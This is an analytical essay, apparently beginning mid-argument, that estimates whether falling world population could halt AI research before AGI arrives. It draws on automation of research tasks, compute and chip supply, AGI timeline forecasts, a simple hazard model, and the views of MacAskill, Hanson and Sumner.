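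Epoch AI has also divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI used this scheme to sort its agents' output in September. Every group had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. People set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI's interviewees said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. Codex's part in GPT-6.2 Astra suggests this may not last, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

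The tasks that still need humans are hard for a shrinking workforce to staff because they depend on talent and experience, and adding average researchers might not help much. But these tasks take up relatively few working hours, so a world with half as many researchers could probably still find enough people to choose the direction of AI research, especially if agents took over most of the engineering. Population decline would do more harm if choosing well required many people to try different ideas in parallel.

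### Why computing capacity is not research effort

*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. At that pace, capacity grows by 1 per cent in less than three days. If agents and people were interchangeable, one year of this growth would offset about 153 years of population decline at 1 per cent a year. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow.

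AI agents and human researchers aren't interchangeable yet. Suppose that agents can do 26 per cent of research tasks, that every task is essential and that people do the rest. Once there are enough agents to do their share, effective research would be 1.35 times its level without AI, and having a thousand times as many agents wouldn't raise it further. Extra computing capacity can still help by allowing more experiments or larger training runs, but it doesn't speed up the people who choose between experiments.

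The speed at which agents take over new tasks is therefore more informative than the number of agents. Anthropic's figures imply that Claude took over about a quarter of the remaining human-led work in the six months from February. In Jones and Tonetti's data for American private business, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks a year. Six months at one company can't establish a long-run rate, and the later tasks will presumably be harder. But Claude's rate could fall by more than 95 per cent and still exceed a population decline of 1 per cent a year.

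This progress is getting harder to measure as models approach the limits of existing tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Mythos Preview could complete tasks lasting at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure without designing new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for public models generally.

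### Chips, power and experiments in a shrinking world

Machines need people to build and maintain them, so population decline could eventually reduce the research done by machines too. The problem is more urgent for chips than for most capital, because chips wear out or become obsolete within several years. If chip production stopped, most of the capacity to run AI agents might be gone in a decade, whereas today's young researchers could work for another forty years.

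However, production would have to fall a long way before this mattered. Sales have been growing so quickly that most AI chips in use are very new. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If sales stopped growing now and each chip lasted five years, the total computing power in use would still more than quadruple before levelling off. If production then fell by 1 per cent a year along with the population, capacity would take about 150 years to return to its present level.

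The danger could come sooner if the shortage of people hit chipmaking. South Korea is one of the main producers of advanced chips, and its new engineers in the late 2040s will come from the few children born there in 2023. Companies could train foreign engineers, automate more of their factories or build new ones elsewhere, but these changes would take years, and some of the practical skills are hard to transfer. A smaller population would also buy fewer phones and computers, so chipmakers would have to spread the enormous fixed cost of developing each new generation of chips over fewer sales.

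Electricity is less of a worry. Power stations last for decades, and a shrinking population would need less electricity for homes, leaving more for data centres. People would still have to maintain and eventually replace the power stations, but a world losing 1 per cent of its population a year would have decades to move workers into that job.

In AI research, most experiments also run on computers. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers who run experiments were running a record number each, on average, partly because the company had more computing power. It expects computing power to become a more important limit as agents remove others. Sciences that experiment on the physical world depend more on people. A drug trial needs patients and nurses, and adding agents can't shorten a ten-year study to one year. But those limits already exist with 8.2 billion people alive, and if the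 population fell by 1 per cent a year, the number of available patients would take about 70 years to halve.

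## AI timelines, population dates and the probability of stagnation first

Population decline can prevent AGI only if nobody has built it by the time research starts to shrink. Most current forecasts put AGI before the peak in world population. *The Luxury of Children* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) puts that peak around 2055, and the UN's central projection puts it in the mid-2080s. AGI and the start of population decline are probably decades apart, although *Is progress possible in an empty world?* (Pethokoukis, 2026) calls it "an amazing coincidence" that smart machines are rising just as humanity declines.

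The supply of young researchers could start to shrink sooner. Worldwide births peaked around 2012, so the number of people in their early twenties should start to fall in the 2030s. Japan passed that point long ago, and Smith (2026), in *Humanity was hitting a wall before AI came*, reports that in 2023 the country had seven million fewer people in their twenties than at the peak. A worldwide shortage of new researchers could therefore plausibly begin in the 2030s at the earliest, though it could be postponed for decades if a growing share of people go into research.

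### Current forecasts of AGI

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, has some of the shortest timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work, which is close to AGI, will arrive before 2028.

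These forecasts have moved quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shortened the group's timelines only slightly. The larger change in November came mainly from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which surprised the group because even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would speed up progress that much by then. METR's estimate rests on evidence that outsiders mostly can't check, so the 2027 forecast could easily be wrong. But even if the remaining time were twenty times as long as the group expects, the superhuman researcher would still arrive around 2050.

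OpenAI is aiming for a similar date. In September it said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and wanted an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 2028 date is a target rather than a forecast, and companies have commercial reasons to set ambitious targets.

The current estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* is 15 April 2030, based on forecasts from about 1,900 people. To count, a system has to pass a range of cognitive and robotics tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine. The estimate was mid-2030 in February 2025 and 2033 that July.

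The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system also has to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

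The 2050 date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. With that included, the experts' answers imply about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and even odds only around 2057, which is close to when Fernández-Villaverde projects that population will peak.

Surveys of AI researchers give later dates, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. According to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 50 per cent chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks by 2047, and at all occupations by 2116. An AI that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap probably comes more from how people react to the wording than from a real difference between the milestones. Treating the two as the same question gives a date of 2073.

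| Source | Date of forecast | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Metaculus | Late 2026 | AI that passes cognitive and robotics tests | April 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
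| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | AI better than humans at all tasks | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | AI better than humans at all occupations | 50% by 2116 |

### Sceptics and the chance of "never"

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that people can hold this view and still expect AI to improve quickly on benchmarks if they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. They then have little reason to change their timelines each time a model sets a benchmark record.

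But a delay of several decades barely strengthens the stagnation argument, because someone who expects AGI in 2060 expects it at about the time population peaks. Population decline would matter much only if AGI were a century or more away at the current pace of research. Very few of today's forecasters think that is likely, although researchers could sound that pessimistic as recently as 2023, when AI Impacts asked them about occupations.

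Few forecasts include a probability that AGI will never be built. An earlier snapshot of the Metaculus question, with 1,499 forecasters, put 1.7 per cent of the probability after December 2199. This covers every reason AGI might not have arrived by then, including war, a ban and AGI being impossible, and it includes cases in which AGI arrives in the 23rd century. The figure deserves little weight because none of the forecasters will be alive to be scored on it.

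Recent experience suggests that the slower forecasts are too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it, though by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

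The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also underestimated AI progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved about a year later. An event with a 60 per cent chance by 2040 can happen in 2026, so this proves little on its own. But in the 2026 survey, the experts also predicted that AI would manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, and Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

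### Turning the dates into a probability

None of these forecasters has calculated the chance that population decline will stop research before AGI arrives. The calculation below is an illustration based on simple assumptions.

The hazard of AGI, written h, is the probability that it arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before. Suppose h stays constant for the 30 years until population peaks, and then falls with research effort by 1 per cent a year, forever. All the years after the peak then add up to 100 years at the original hazard, so the chance of never reaching AGI is

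exp(−h × (30 + 100))

Nobody knows h, so the table weights four possible values. The weights are a judgement, chosen to give a 78 per cent chance of AGI by 2100, close to the panel's 80 per cent. They imply a 57 per cent chance by 2050, which is higher than the panel's because progress has been fast since the survey.

| Yearly hazard until the peak | AGI before the peak | AGI never | Weight | Share of all "never" outcomes |
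|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14% | 52% | 10% | 46% |
| 1% | 26% | 27% | 20% | 48% |
| 3% | 59% | 2% | 30% | 5% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.0002% | 40% | Almost 0% |

The weighted average chance of never reaching AGI is 11 per cent. About 95 per cent of that chance comes from the two slowest cases, though together they have only 30 per cent of the weight. The result therefore depends mainly on how likely it is that AGI is a century or more away, and hardly at all on whether it takes five years or fifteen. Someone more impressed by the progress of 2026 might weight the four cases at 2, 5, 23 and 70 per cent, which would give a 93 per cent chance of AGI by 2100 and a 3 per cent chance of never reaching it.

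The model can also convert other people's forecasts for 2100 into a probability that AGI is never built. In the model, almost exactly half of the world's total opportunity to build AGI comes by 2100. If the hazard were known, the probability of never building AGI would therefore be the square of the probability of not building it by 2100, so the panel's 20 per cent would become 4 per cent. Uncertainty about the hazard raises the answer to 11 per cent, because if the world hasn't built AGI by 2100, AGI is probably hard to build and the world is likely to keep failing.

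For the same reason, the outlook would be much worse if the population peaked before AGI was built. On the original weights, the chance of this is 38 per cent. By then, the average hazard would have fallen from about 5 per cent to 2 per cent, and the chance of never reaching AGI would be 30 per cent.

Demographers disagree about when population will peak, but the date makes little difference to the chance of "never". If the peak comes in 60 years, as the UN expects, the chance is 9 per cent instead of 11. If research effort starts to fall in only ten years, because there are fewer young people, it is 14 per cent.

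The assumption that the hazard is proportional to research effort, which Davidson rejected, matters more. Averaging over several hazards partly answers his objection, because continued failure to build AGI shifts weight towards the lower ones. But the lowest hazard used here is 0.5 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the chance that AGI is never built is 88 per cent, so someone who gave that hazard much weight would get a higher probability of stagnation first.

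But the calculation leaves out likely growth in the number of researchers and any further help from machines. In the earlier scenario where research intensity rises until 2084, future research amounts to about 640 years of today's effort instead of 130. At a hazard of 0.5 per cent, this reduces the chance of never reaching AGI from 52 per cent to 4 per cent.

### The decline has to last, and nothing else can come first

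The 11 per cent applies only if population keeps falling until research has practically ended and never recovers. That is much less likely than a decline lasting a century or two, because a few groups with many children would be enough to end the decline. If the chance of an endless decline is one in ten, which is a guess, the chance that population decline prevents AGI in this way is about 1 per cent.

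A nuclear war that destroys civilisation, an engineered pandemic or a permanent ban could also prevent AGI. It would be wrong to add separate probabilities for these events to the figure for population decline, because all these risks act over the same period. If a pandemic wiped out humanity in 2150, low birth rates would not be the reason AGI never arrived, even if they would eventually have prevented it.

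Stagnation takes so long that there is more time for another event to permanently stop AGI first. If research effort declines by 1 per cent a year, it takes about 300 years after peaking to fall to 5 per cent of its peak. If all other events that could permanently stop AGI have a combined chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, there is a 72 per cent chance that none of them happens over 330 years. This reduces the probability of stagnation coming first from 1 per cent to about 0.8 per cent, or to about 0.2 per cent with the weights that put more trust in recent progress.

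Population decline could do harm even if it eventually stopped. Suppose the population falls for 200 years after its peak and then stabilises at 13.5 per cent of that peak, or about 1.2 billion people if the peak was 9 billion. An original hazard of 0.5 per cent a year would fall to about 0.07 per cent, making the average wait for AGI around 1,500 years. If other events that would prevent AGI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, one would come before AGI about 60 per cent of the time. Population decline would then have contributed to the failure by delaying AGI, even though another event prevented it.

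### MacAskill's estimates

In an endnote to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill described roughly four paths the world could take this century and gave stagnation the highest probability, 35 per cent. He gave 30 per cent to faster-than-exponential growth, perhaps because of AI, and about 3 per cent to a takeover by AI. The 35 per cent covers slower economic growth for any reason other than a catastrophe, and he expected progress to restart eventually, so it is not an estimate of the chance that AGI never arrives.

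MacAskill thought the restart could take a very long time. He argued that even someone who is 90 per cent sure that stagnation would last only a couple of centuries should expect it to last over a thousand years on average if they see a 10 per cent chance of it lasting ten thousand years. The arithmetic is correct, but 1,000 of the roughly 1,180 years come from the unlikely case, in which every country fails to restart research for ten thousand years. MacAskill suggests this could happen if the world shared a single culture hostile to science, if too few people were left, or if catastrophes kept setting recovery back, but the world would have to stay that way for about twice as long as writing has existed.

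Forecasters who expected AGI sooner thought stagnation much less likely. Samotsvety (2023), a group known for accurate forecasting, reported that in 2022 its members had put the probability of AGI at 32 per cent by late 2042 and 73 per cent by 2100, and that they had since raised both. Five members estimated the chance of stagnation this century at 5 per cent, with individual answers from 1 to 10 per cent. Besides AI, some countries might turn to technologies that are now taboo, such as genetic enhancement, if stagnation started to look likely.

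MacAskill has since changed his mind about AI, telling 80,000 Hours that he takes the idea of human-level AI within three to five years "really quite seriously". This should lower his estimate of stagnation, because he treats fast AI progress and stagnation as alternatives. In 2022, stagnation made up about half of the probability he gave to futures without an AI takeoff or takeover. If he now gave 80 per cent to an AI takeoff or takeover and divided the rest as before, stagnation would drop from 35 to about 10 per cent.

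### What Hanson has said since 2023

Hanson went further than MacAskill and expected a long pause by default. Before he became interested in fertility, he already expected AI to take a very long time, so population decline mostly added a deadline for building it.

Hanson has not obviously become more optimistic about the timing. In Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson*, an interview recorded about ten years after his book *The Age of Em*, he says he has come to "fear and maybe even expect" that the future in the book will arrive later than he had hoped. The book is about emulations, computer copies of individual human brains, so the remark is weak evidence about his view of other kinds of AI. He still sees a substantial chance that emulations will be the first human-level AI. In the long run, he expects AI to replace humans as the dominant form of life, much as industrial societies replaced farming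 ones.

Hanson has also broadened his explanation of the danger to "cultural drift", the idea that a rich and connected world no longer weeds out harmful cultural changes. Low fertility would be one symptom. The podcast host Ivan presents cultural drift as Hanson's latest research topic in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson* summarises his warning that the present world order will probably collapse and be replaced by a more adaptive one unless it changes course drastically. If he is right, paying people to have more children might not be enough, because the same drift could also turn societies against innovation.

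Hanson is more pessimistic about AI than the expert panel. He doubted that the world would make enough progress before stagnation to reach human-level AI. In his middle scenario, the remaining progress equals what uninterrupted growth would produce by about 2097. The panel gives an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. The disagreement has little to do with demography, since someone who accepted his whole population forecast but shared the panel's view of AI could still expect AGI to arrive in time.

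### Whether AI makes demographic forecasts useless

Sumner argues in *Fertility and the AI event horizon* that rapid AI progress may create a point beyond which nobody can forecast any social trend, including fertility. He considers a future without superintelligence in which billions of robots with human-level intelligence do almost all the work. Fertility could fall further because people have so many amusements, or rise because raising children has become cheap and families give people's lives meaning. Sumner says he has no idea which would happen.

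This is a good reason to distrust any population figure for 2100. But the stagnation argument uses a population forecast that assumes AGI doesn't arrive, and in that case Sumner's robots wouldn't exist. The UN's projection could be completely wrong because of AGI and still be a reasonable guide to what would have happened without it. The forecast without AGI is still uncertain, because weaker AI could also affect birth rates, for example by replacing partners with chatbots or making young people's jobs less secure.

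People who worry about low fertility often reply that it is unsafe to assume AI will solve the problem. Sumner makes a similar point about public debt, that governments should not budget as if they will win the AI "lottery". He leans towards thinking superintelligence may not be possible in the near or medium term, but he still expects AI to change society radically.

This reply is right about policy, but it doesn't make stagnation more probable. A 1 per cent chance of losing most of the future would justify some precautions, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. How much governments should do now is harder to say. Higher birth rates would hardly affect research before the 2050s, and by then it should be much clearer whether AGI is close. But if fertility recovers later, the population will be permanently smaller than if it had recovered sooner, and governments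 would still have to find out how to raise birth rates.

### What would make the stagnation route more likely

The same calculation can show which developments would revive the argument. The table uses the original weights and again assumes that the population never stops shrinking. It also assumes that every halt to AI development starts now.

| Development | Chance of never reaching AGI |
|---|---|
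| None | 11% |
| 10-year halt to AI development | 12% |
| 30-year halt | 15% |
| 100-year halt | 27% |
| 200-year halt | 50% |
| AI stalls, leaving only the two slowest cases | 36% |
| Population falls 3.35% a year after the peak | 23% |

Hanson warned that deliberately slowing AI would make his deadline harder to meet. It would, but a pause of the length most people discuss would make very little difference. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because its forecasters think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. If such a pause lasted ten years, it would add about one percentage point to the chance of never reaching AGI, even if nobody learned anything useful during it.

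A halt to AI development would have to last about a century to change this conclusion, and might be hard to sustain for that long. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that once AI drives most economic growth, stopping it will mean stopping nearly all growth, so a pause now would be like pausing electricity in 1880. The economic harm would be even greater in a country that was losing workers every year. However, governments have tightly controlled some technologies for decades, and a catastrophe caused by AI could make people willing to accept large losses to prevent another. If a halt did last for centuries, it would be the main reason AGI never arrived, and population decline would make it harder to restart development.

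A plateau is more worrying because nobody would have to enforce it. AI might take over most of the engineering in research but remain poor at choosing projects and judging results, however much computing power companies gave it. The fast cases in the calculation would then become much less plausible. The tools would still help. If they permanently made researchers 1.35 times as productive, the lowest of the recent estimates for Anthropic, the 36 per cent would fall to 25, provided the hazard didn't already include that gain. A plateau would look like an ordinary slowdown at first, and it would take ten or twenty years of little progress, despite heavy spending, to show that something more fundamental was wrong.

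Of these developments, much faster depopulation would take the longest to appear. The 3.35 per cent rate requires the whole world, including Africa, to settle at South Korea's current fertility, and population momentum would then delay the full effect for decades. Faster depopulation alone would raise the chance of never reaching AGI from 11 to 23 per cent. Combined with a plateau that left only the two slowest cases, it would raise it to about 61 per cent.
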